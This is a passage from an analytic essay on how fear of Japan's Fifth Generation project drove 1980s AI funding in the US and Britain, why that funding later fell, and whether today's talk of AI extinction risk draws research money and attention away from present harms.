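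By his own account, Cooper deliberately exaggerated, which is the hardest charge to prove against people who warn about superintelligence. But his confession deserves some suspicion. Garvey notes that after the Japanese project disappointed its backers, many people in American computing claimed they had never taken it seriously. A former official might prefer to remember himself as a cunning salesman rather than as someone who was fooled. The confession is also not evidence about Feigenbaum, Dertouzos or Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, who seem to have been sincerely worried.

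The Pentagon also had an unusually large amount of money to spend. Before leaving office, Jimmy Carter recommended increasing the 1982 defence budget by $26.4 billion, and Reagan soon recommended adding another $32.6 billion. The $50 million that Cooper wanted for his first year was less than a sixth of 1 per cent of Reagan's addition. Cooper had helped to plan the build-up and present it to Congress, so he knew what the generals and the politicians wanted to hear. He might have raised much less with the same story about Japan when budgets were tighter.

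### British and European money

Alarm about Japan also led the British government to fund AI. In 1982, at the request of the information technology industry, it set up a committee under John Alvey to consider a joint research programme, and on 28 April 1983 it accepted most of the committee's proposals. According to Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, the research would cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay around £200 million. It would fund all of the £50 million of work done in universities and half of the £300 million done by companies. The programme covered four areas: software engineering, microchips, the ways people interact with computers, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", the British name for Feigenbaum's kind of AI.

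In the House of Lords, Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, said that the Japanese were making a major national effort and that Britain had to respond. Lord Avebury, a Liberal, asked how much Japan was spending. Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial".

The opposition speakers used the same threat to demand more money. Labour's Lord Bruce of Donington complained that the government had taken eight months to respond to the report and was offering about £34 million less than the committee had recommended. He also congratulated Margaret Thatcher's ministers on their conversion to public funding, since they usually held that industry should pay for its own research. Neither he nor Avebury questioned the danger from Japan, though Avebury asked whether Britain might work with the Japanese on some projects.

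According to Hansard, the ministries for industry, education and defence would share Alvey's £200 million cost and find the money within their existing budgets for the government's planning period. In Britain, the alarm about Japan therefore moved public money towards computing, presumably at the expense of other research or other industries. In the United States, Strategic Computing added money on top of DARPA's existing computer budget. This made the programme easier to sell to computer scientists, because none of them had to lose a grant to pay for it.

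The European Community had a similar programme, ESPRIT, on which Garvey says it planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years. Japan's announcement is more likely to have inspired ESPRIT than the huge budget of Strategic Computing, which Garvey credits. Trefgarne told the Lords in April 1983 that ESPRIT already existed and that British companies had been taking part. DARPA was still drafting its plan then, and Congress didn't approve it until December. The American money may have helped the Europeans argue for a larger budget later, but it can't have given them the idea. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, writes that Japan's announcement came as a shock at first and that Western researchers then quickly reoriented their work to match it.

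American companies responded too, with their own money. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, invited 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, in which rival firms would do research together. Many of the founders wanted no government funds because of the red tape. McCarthy, who was scornful of the book, welcomed MCC. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting the damages that such joint ventures could face under competition law to a third of the usual level.

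### Whether the book came first

The dates don't support Garvey's claim that the United States responded "within months" of the book, with MCC and then Strategic Computing. McCarthy's draft refers to notes he made on 27 June 1983, so the book was probably out by then. Thornburg called it recent in COMPUTE!'s July issue, so it may have appeared some weeks earlier, in the spring. The known newspaper reviews date from August.

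| Step | Date | Was the book out? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn proposes a large computing programme to Cooper | autumn 1981 | no |
| Company leaders meet in Orlando to plan MCC | early 1982 | no |
| The British government receives the Alvey report | September 1982 | no |
| Kahn writes his first plan, with Japan as the threat | September 1982 | no |
| Companies found MCC | January 1983 | almost certainly not |
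| Battista urges Cooper to ask for more money | April 1983 | unclear |
| Britain accepts the Alvey plan, with ESPRIT already under way | 28 April 1983 | unclear |
| Kahn writes his second plan, with the Soviet Union as the threat | May 1983 | unclear |
| Conway's team completes the final plan | 28 October 1983 | yes |
| Congress approves Strategic Computing and Reagan signs | 8 December 1983 | yes |

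The book can't have started any of these programmes. Even if it was in the shops by April, the British ministers were answering a report they had received seven months earlier. The book also didn't lead DARPA to ask for more money. Kahn wanted at least $648 million in 1982, before the book came out, and the final plan, which came afterwards, asked for about $600 million for its first phase. The book may well have made it easier for members of Congress to vote for the money in December, which is roughly what Feigenbaum claimed when he said it "helped sell that project".

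Feigenbaum began lecturing long before the book came out, and his lectures could have had an earlier effect. But Dertouzos was also raising the alarm by early 1982, and anyone who followed the computer industry could read about the Japanese announcement. Without Feigenbaum's lectures, governments would probably still have heard that Japan was ahead.

The Tokyo announcement came before every step in the table except possibly Kahn's proposal, which arrived at about the same time. Kahn wanted more money for reasons unrelated to Tokyo, but within a year Japan had become his main argument. The alarm was therefore a justification for the American programme, not the reason for it. It seems to have mattered more in Britain, where the industry asked for the Alvey committee because it was worried about foreign competition, and ministers said openly that they were responding to Japan.

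Critics of the book had even less influence on these decisions. Weizenbaum's review appeared a day before DARPA finished its plan, and the file containing McCarthy's draft is dated 23 November, about two weeks before the vote. McCarthy had seen the Japanese project himself and gave good reasons to think it would miss its more ambitious goals, but by then both governments had been acting on the threat for more than a year.

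### Threats and promises

Garvey uses the episode to support a larger argument about how AI researchers raise money. In the 1950s and 1960s they made promises, such as Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would become chess champion, and the Pentagon paid for their research. They didn't keep these promises, and by the early 1970s officials no longer believed them. Garvey thinks Feigenbaum then found another way to seek funding, which was to warn that Japan would build thinking machines.

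This describes the sale to Congress well. It also explains why someone like Battista, who would have had trouble judging whether expert systems worked, was so easily persuaded. He had seen what Japanese companies had done to American carmakers and expected the same to happen to American computer makers.

But Garvey overstates how desperate Feigenbaum was. He describes Feigenbaum as "starved of funding" and thrown out of Eden, a phrase Feigenbaum himself had used. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum said that Eden ended with the Mansfield amendment, a law that made the Pentagon justify its research in military terms, and that bureaucracy followed. The mid-1970s were a rough time to defend AI at DARPA, but he recalled only small cuts to his own budget, if any. Earlier, a DARPA official had told him that his funding request was too small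 and that he should double it. Other researchers did suffer badly in those years, so Garvey may be right about the field as a whole.

According to the same interview, after the amendment Feigenbaum and his colleagues tried to explain how their work would help the military, about which they knew almost nothing. DARPA's staff found their explanations silly and added to the proposals their own military justifications, which the researchers never saw. When students obtained the documents and confronted McCarthy with what he was supposedly working on, he said he had never heard of it. A decade later Cooper did much the same thing on a larger scale. In both cases, officials who knew what politicians wanted made the claims that persuaded people to pay, and a critic who examined only the researchers' honesty would have missed those claims.

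In 1983, the case for funding AI still relied on promises as well as threats. Japan's plan frightened only people who believed that somebody could build reasoning machines within about ten years, which was an old promise. DARPA's final plan also made many promises, with target dates running to 1993. Cooper needed the threat to make the matter urgent and the promises to show what the money would buy. The promises were riskier because people could check them, and some of the targets caused problems for DARPA later, when budgets tightened.

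Salesmanship therefore explains more of the American decision than Garvey's thesis does. Kahn wanted money before the threat appeared, the threat changed from Japan to the Soviet Union when that suited the Pentagon, and Cooper gave each audience the argument it liked best. He and his colleagues talked to computer scientists first about research funds, then about Japan, and only then about weapons. Salesmanship doesn't explain why Britain also spent the money, since it had no Cooper and no defence boom on the American scale. The British decision is hard to explain without the fear of Japan.

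Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that a historian with an agenda had portrayed Kahn as looking after his friends in the research community, and that this did no justice to Kahn's vision. Kahn did have a vision, by most accounts a serious one, but he also had friends among the researchers. Allen Newell once said of DARPA's computing office, IPTO, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves."

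By Garvey's figures, Strategic Computing, ESPRIT and Alvey together were to cost about $3 billion, six times as much as the Japanese project that prompted them. Much of this money went to microchips and other hardware rather than AI, and some of it came from industry. Garvey also quotes someone at a conference on Strategic Computing who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

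## Whether disappointment and bad press closed the budgets, 1984 to 1993

British AI researchers had already lost much of their public funding ten years before the Alvey programme restored it. This was an AI winter, a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. A popular explanation is that researchers promise too much, journalists turn against them, and officials stop paying. If that is right, bad press can end research funding, much as fear of Japan helped to start it. The British case helps test this explanation because the funders received a damning report almost a year before the argument reached television.

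### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, then the main public funder of British university science, had helped to pay for Edinburgh University's AI department. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill finished his survey of AI in July 1972, and early the next year the council published it with comments from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He offered it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) cites an estimate that he charged £491.40 for 39 days.

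Lighthill saw respectable progress in automating particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, and in using computers to model the brain. He was much more doubtful about general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two. He argued that the case for treating AI as a single field depended on these robots, and that they had disappointed people most. He also guessed at why anyone built them, though the council could not judge from such guesses whether a robot would work. He suggested that scientists might feel obliged to serve the public's taste for robots, or that, as some had argued, men might do creative work to make up for being unable to bear children.

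By his account, the council wanted help with a growing number of grant applications. Others give less neutral reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), Jim Howe recalls that the council had heard about quarrels among senior staff in the department, which he later ran. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council also feared that British AI wasn't delivering what it had promised, and worried about the price of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted.

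Agar found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. He also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Such a reviewer was very likely to share a funder's doubts about general-purpose robots. The council seems to have selected a sceptic, whether or not Flowers intended it, though Lighthill may still have been right.

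In the BBC debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973, Lighthill faced three AI researchers: Donald Michie, Richard Gregory and John McCarthy. By then Flowers had had the report for almost a year. Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, wrote a reply in August 1972 and took the dispute to New Scientist the following February. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers in May. Unlike the broadcast, the report was meant to help the council decide on requests for money, as McCarthy explained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Neither Bushell nor Howe dates the council's cuts, so the debate could have hardened the council's view, but both trace the damage to the report.

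Favourable publicity may have harmed AI researchers more than the television debate did. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who thought a "surfeit of publicity" and the field's light teaching duties had made other university departments hostile to AI.

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Howe that the loss of confidence lasted a decade. British AI research survived the report, although some accounts claim it was completely dismantled. Edinburgh reorganised its quarrelling groups into a single department in 1974 and launched its first undergraduate AI course that year. David Warren, a researcher there, developed a version of the programming language Prolog that, according to Howe, strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. That project, which British ministers responded to as a threat in 1983, had therefore drawn on work from a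 department that British funders had lost faith in.

Expert opinion had also changed by then. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, but in October 1982 he and a colleague recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Howe credits the recovery to successful applications of AI, particularly expert systems. Lighthill claimed in a letter in November 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by sidelining Michie.

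### What the 1984 panel predicted

At their annual conference in Austin in August 1984, eight months after Congress approved Strategic Computing, American AI researchers held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript.

Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, though he thought even a milder version unlikely. Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles wouldn't move, the Fifth Generation project would get nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter".

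Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science magazine, had just come from a seminar that the writer Isaac Asimov ran for people from all walks of life. He found the participants' fears of AI as strong and as exaggerated as their hopes. They worried that computers would spy on them, take their jobs or make them cogs in a faceless machine. He did not list a fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Waldrop advised researchers to work out a position on these worries, as physicists did on arms control, but without spreading panic. Reporters would then have less need to seek sensational headlines.

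Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Companies such as Exxon and Xerox were setting up AI groups, and he had found that many of the people in them had little training beyond reading a book. He predicted that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank had started companies himself, and he admitted his own part in the hype. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and he had replied, wrongly, that he could probably do it all in ten years.

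John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He expected them to learn from the experience and carry on if a program was useful, even if it was less useful than they had hoped. A member of the audience replied that the companies with the least training expected a great deal and were spending much of the money.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures, but also enough successes to keep the money coming. When reminded that DARPA had sharply cut its speech recognition research in the 1970s, he said he thought that programme had lost out to newer ideas and saw no chance of the same thing happening again. He was confident partly because of the support within DARPA, whose director, Robert Cooper, had enthusiastically endorsed Strategic Computing, but Cooper left the agency the following year.

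Histories of AI often credit this panel with predicting a chain reaction: pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, then to the funders, and end serious research. They usually cite Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field. Some versions name Marvin Minsky of MIT among those who predicted it. The transcript contains no such chain, and Minsky wasn't on the panel. Waldrop mentioned him only as another guest at Asimov's seminar. In Drew McDermott's worst case the projects fail first, and in Schank's prediction the companies complain first. Waldrop, the one journalist on the panel, doubted that sensational coverage had much effect on serious decision-makers. Crevier may have got the idea from somebody else, but the panel's discussion is no evidence that bad press closes budgets.

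### Where the money went

Private buyers turned away before the governments did. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on in-house departments. Many bought LISP machines, computers designed to run the language most American AI researchers used. In 1987 the market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year because ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun could now do the same work. Their makers would have been in trouble even if every expert system had worked perfectly. But many expert systems were expensive to update and could make grotesque mistakes when a case didn't fit their rules.

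Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. Robert Kahn, who had fought for Strategic Computing while he worked there, had left two years earlier. Schwartz thought expert systems were little more than clever programming. He wanted DARPA to back the few technologies that were about to advance quickly, and he didn't think AI was one of them. In 1988 the agency cancelled new spending on AI under Strategic Computing.

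DARPA kept funding computing. Strategic Computing cost roughly $1 billion over the decade to 1993, compared with the $600 million requested in the original plan for the first phase, but a growing share went to supercomputers with many processors working in parallel. Some AI projects also survived, including one that produced a program the army used to plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War. By some accounts, that program repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI, though this claim is favorable to DARPA.

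The Alvey programme, by contrast, ended when its five years of funding ran out and ministers declined to pay for a second phase on the same scale, which fitted their usual view that industry should pay for its own research. Alvey had allowed Edinburgh's AI department to grow from 4 academic staff to 15, and Howe describes no second collapse there when the programme finished. In 1989 the university won a large research centre for studying language and communication, and the department shared the top rating in national assessments of research that year and in 1992.

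Japan's Fifth Generation project also reached its planned end, in 1992, after costing more than $400 million. It had built parallel computers, as McCarthy had expected in 1983, but not machines that understood ordinary speech and reasoned with common sense. The government offered the software to anyone who wanted it and began another computing programme the same year.

Drew McDermott's unlikely worst case was therefore right about many of the failures, but wrong about how completely the money would vanish.

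| The worst case in 1984 | By 1993 |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll | The vehicle had learned to follow roads, but never made the planned 50-kilometre drive across country. DARPA cut AI and kept spending on other computing |
| The Fifth Generation gets nowhere and Japan gives up computing | The project missed its main AI goals, but Japan started a new programme |
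| Every start-up fails | Most companies built around LISP did |
| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field, though some customers kept their systems |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Money became much scarcer, but Edinburgh and some DARPA projects still had it |
| Researchers rename their work | One large company was already saying "knowledge systems" in 1984 |

### Why AI lost out

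Missed deadlines can't fully explain the American cuts. DARPA's plan set targets running to 1993, so some weren't yet due when Schwartz turned against AI. He judged that no breakthrough was coming, and the field's record made that easy to defend. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec blamed similar cuts in the 1970s on his colleagues' proposals, in which they promised DARPA more each time because they felt they couldn't promise less. Strategic Computing repeated the pattern when it promised a system that would understand speech in a noisy cockpit, only a few years after DARPA gave up on an earlier attempt to let pilots command a computer by voice.

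Tighter defence budgets forced choices about what to fund. American defence spending, adjusted for inflation, began to fall after 1985, and in December 1985 Congress passed a law meant to force down the deficit. In 1983, a sceptic in Schwartz's job might have let AI keep its money because there was enough for everyone. But tighter budgets don't explain why supercomputers gained funding while AI lost it, and they have little to do with Britain or Japan, whose programmes were mainly industrial.

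Schank's theory about big business fits the order of events, since the commercial market collapsed a year before DARPA cancelled its new AI spending. But Schwartz had his own objections, which didn't come from company presidents. The United States had funded AI partly because Kahn wanted the money before anyone mentioned Japan, and much of that funding ended because Schwartz didn't want to spend it on AI.

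Bad press is the weakest explanation for the cuts. Joseph Weizenbaum's scathing review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book didn't stop Congress from paying for Strategic Computing, and the British television debate came after the report it was about. Journalists may have made AI less fashionable and so easier to cut, but no official involved is known to have given press coverage as a reason. The disappointment that mattered was among a few people who controlled grants or advised those who did.

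### How far the 1980s are a guide to today

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "winter" partly because it suggests that another one is bound to come, and partly because AI is a bundle of technologies that people went on developing when trust and funding were low. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American computing society's AI group nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, in what should have been the depths of the first winter. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds, so the winters had not put an end to overpromising.

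Cutting off AI's funding would be much harder now. In 1988 the head of one office could change the prospects of the whole field, but no official has that power over a company like Anthropic, which gets its money from customers and investors. Safety research is closer to AI's position in 1988 because it depends heavily on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The comparison is weakest on the purpose of the alarms. Edward Feigenbaum wanted the government to pay for more AI research, sooner, while many people who warn about superintelligence want the research to slow down or stop. If Congress did everything MIRI asks, the leading AI companies would have to abandon their main project. The 1980s show that an alarm can bring public money to people who were already looking for it, but not that anyone who warns of extinction has the same motive.

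Some appeals today resemble those of 1983. The super PAC network Leading the Future uses competition with China to argue for light regulation, much as Kahn used Japan to argue for a larger budget. Researchers who ask for grants to make AI safe are in somewhat the same position as Feigenbaum, since they want governments to respond to a threat by funding their own kind of work. Funders could reasonably ask them for dated targets, as Cooper asked Kahn, though most of the dates Cooper got were too optimistic.

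## Whether money and attention have changed what researchers study

In 1988, DARPA cancelled new spending on AI but kept paying for supercomputers, so money shifted from one group of computer scientists to another. Critics of the warnings about superintelligence think something similar is happening within AI research today. They argue that the focus on extinction takes money and attention away from people who study the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance, which is usually called the distraction argument.

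Even before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that vivid stories about superintelligence kept the public from understanding what the technology could currently do. The complaint became much louder in May 2023. On the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Timnit Gebru compared the constant talk of extinction to an attack in which a hacker floods a server with traffic so that nobody else can reach it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who relayed the comparison to VentureBeat, added that the talk puts social pressure on researchers who work on other risks.

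Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, accepted that a person can worry about both kinds of harm, because worry "is in infinite supply", but said that research funding and attention are limited. He also thought that the people who spoke most about extinction were already among the best funded, and could influence governments, industry and philanthropy. Sara Hooker thought this left less room for other work, such as making models produce fewer false statements and adapting models for other parts of the world.

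*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how a focus on extinction could distract from other problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The writers point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, but societies spend little on preventing it because climate change is more pressing. They want research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority. Strict rules on advanced AI would affect Google, where Agüera y Arcas works. His three co-writers hold university posts.

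They also claim that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true." If attention is finite, work on bias also takes time from work on extinction. But they argue that a rogue superintelligence would need things that don't yet exist, such as a fully automated economy, and that people who deal with today's flawed AI would have many chances to stop it before it had them. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly would reject this argument. Whether concern about extinction is a "distraction" depends on how likely extinction is. Counts of papers and grants can show that researchers changed subject, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

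Natasha Lennard (2026) makes a version of this argument about executives rather than researchers. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept in September, calls talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid known harms, whatever the executives believe. Lennard found it suspicious that Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke up just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. If they were trying to change the subject, they don't seem to have calmed voters, judging by November's exit poll.

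### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't fit them to the results.

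Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

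The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that wasn't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results, and a dash means the study didn't use that measure.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
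| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, and in the first study also made them rate AI as more capable of causing present harm. In the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

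The 0.42-point fall in the second study is the best evidence here for the distraction argument, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051; the usual limit is 0.05). The third study was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction, so the fall may well have been chance. But the third study wasn't an exact repeat, because all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British.

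A bigger problem is that the experiments measured worry, the one thing Riedl had said was in infinite supply. Participants who had just read about extinction still had to rate present harms, because those harms were on the questionnaire. A newspaper reader may never come across present harms if the editor runs a story about extinction instead, which is closer to what Gebru meant by a flooded server.

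Survey experiments can't show how a minister or a foundation divides a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the result as evidence that talk of long-term risks doesn't easily distract individuals from present ones, but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulation. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

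Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while extinction was in the news. Attention to one danger from a technology may well draw attention to its other dangers. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want to mobilise the public, so they had a strong reason to find out which messages work. All this evidence predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on the front pages.

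### What researchers publish

Research on AI safety has grown very quickly, though its size depends on what one counts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, uses a very broad definition and covers articles worldwide. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the three largest machine-learning conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers ten conferences, including three on ethics, and counts only work on highly capable systems. All three used AI models to sort the papers.

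| Count | Years | Safety papers | Share of the papers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

In both counts of conference papers, safety's share rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4 per cent or slightly more the next year. The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so the dates can't separate their effects. The subject matter suggests that ChatGPT had more influence, since Silva found that safety researchers increasingly worked on attacking and constraining language models.

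Silva believes the distraction argument and writes that AI safety has shifted political attention "through political and monetary influence". But the paper doesn't measure funding, and its counts only partly support the argument. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6 to 6 per cent of papers accepted by the ten conferences. Safety papers grew faster and overtook them in 2025, with 1,282. Together, safety and ethics grew from about 5 to 12 per cent of accepted papers.

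The critics have a stronger case at the technical conferences, where most AI researchers publish. By 2025, ethics had slipped to 4.2 per cent of papers there, while safety made up 6.4 per cent. Ethics might also have grown faster everywhere if safety hadn't become fashionable. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller use co-authorship records to study the divide between the two fields. Following the same researchers from year to year would show how many left one field for the other, which a count of papers cannot show.

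Most of the new safety papers don't seem to be about extinction. Silva found that 72 per cent of them were about working out what happens inside a model, attacking it to find weaknesses, or training it to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has similar categories and puts 101 of its 2,328 papers in those four, still under 5 per cent.

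These counts may miss much of the relevant research. Neither includes preprints, company reports or forum posts, where much of the work on AI that deceives its developers appears. A researcher may also study a model's internal workings because she fears extinction, but not mention that fear in her paper's abstract.

An earlier review found even less about extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data that makes a program classify things less accurately. Only some papers discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of older engineering work, such as aircraft safety. But they searched for papers containing words such as "robust", which was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary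 engineering. Their search also stopped in November 2023, before the fastest growth, and left out online forums such as LessWrong.

The critics could still reply that present harms are being neglected. Only 11 per cent of Silva's safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, a share that barely changed as the field grew, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race. The gap is partly due to the definitions, as Silva acknowledges, because most work on social bias was classified as ethics. Still, a government that funds more "safety" research to learn how AI affects its citizens will mostly get research on other questions.

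### Whether the grants moved or were added

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched the papers for the names of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or about 16 per cent, even though the list included the main AI companies as well as charities. Across all the years, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, the largest donor. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the organisations' affiliations, but the donors still can't have paid directly for most of the growth.

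They may have helped indirectly by making the subject respectable before other people took it up. The post had a grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, so readers might have expected it to give that community more credit than it does.

If the donors had not feared a catastrophe, most of them would probably have funded causes outside AI rather than studies of biased software. If so, their grants added to research on AI without taking anything from work on present harms.

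The little evidence available suggests that donors who fund work on AI's present effects didn't cut it, at least at first. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organisations continued to get funding after extinction became a public issue. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021, then $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying over how many years. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in 2023 might not have shown up until later. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record of their grants since.

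A direct trade-off is more likely in government budgets and university departments, where one committee may choose between a project on bias and one on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues, who find the distraction argument largely unsupported, accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritize removing biased material from a model's training data, which might be useless against a machine that escapes control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that the more urgent harms should come first, especially now that researchers have less money.

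Some governments openly want to influence which research gets funded. Singapore organised a conference in May 2026 to drive public and private investment in safety research, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). To find out whether such efforts take money from research on present harms, a study would have to classify everything a public funder paid for before and after it began to favour safety, and check whether its total budget had grown. No such study appears to exist for any large funder.

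### Old projects under a new name

In 1984 Drew McDermott imagined AI researchers dropping the name of their field once it could no longer attract grants. Researchers now have the opposite temptation, to add the fashionable name "AI safety" to their work. Someone who has spent ten years making image classifiers less sensitive to noise could describe the same project as "robustness" in one grant application and "AI safety" in the next. The second label wouldn't be dishonest, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would also count the project as safety.

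If many people relabelled other work as safety research, part of the field's growth would be an illusion. Silva tried to guard against this by putting general work on reliability in a separate category, citing a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing". The remaining papers were also more centrally about safety in later years, whereas widespread relabelling would probably have made them less so. But this finding depends on the weakest part of the method. A second AI model's ratings of whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue in each paper agreed only moderately with the first model's, after adjusting for chance.

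The evidence is clearer in research on racial harm. If money and attention were flowing to safety, researchers who study how AI treats different races would have a reason to call their subject a safety problem. Silva found 254 papers focused on race, and only three described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others could easily have done so, because they showed that filters meant to block toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers still presented this as a question of ethics.

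The researchers with perhaps the most to gain from relabelling their work as safety research mostly haven't done so, at least in print. They may have done it in their grant applications. A researcher can promise a foundation work on safety and then publish a paper about fairness, and only the foundation could compare the two. Funders could check for relabelling fairly easily by comparing an applicant's new proposal with earlier ones, but they publish very little about what applicants tell them.

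### What companies want studied

Companies may have more influence on academic research than donors do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability were the subject of 20 per cent of the companies' papers (255 of 1,272) and 14 per cent of the universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and did little research on policy or on the risks that appear after a product's release.

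Companies have commercial reasons for these priorities. A model that does what its users intend is a better product, and testing finds faults before customers do. Research on what happens after release is more likely to produce bad publicity. It is also closest to what the critics want studied, so they have some reason to complain. But the companies' research has mostly shifted to making their models work properly, rather than to extinction.

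Academic safety research looks rather similar to the companies' research, with alignment training and attacks on models among its largest subjects. This might be because companies influence what academics study, or because both groups study the same chatbots and notice the same faults. The figures on company papers can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because they cover only what the companies chose to study.

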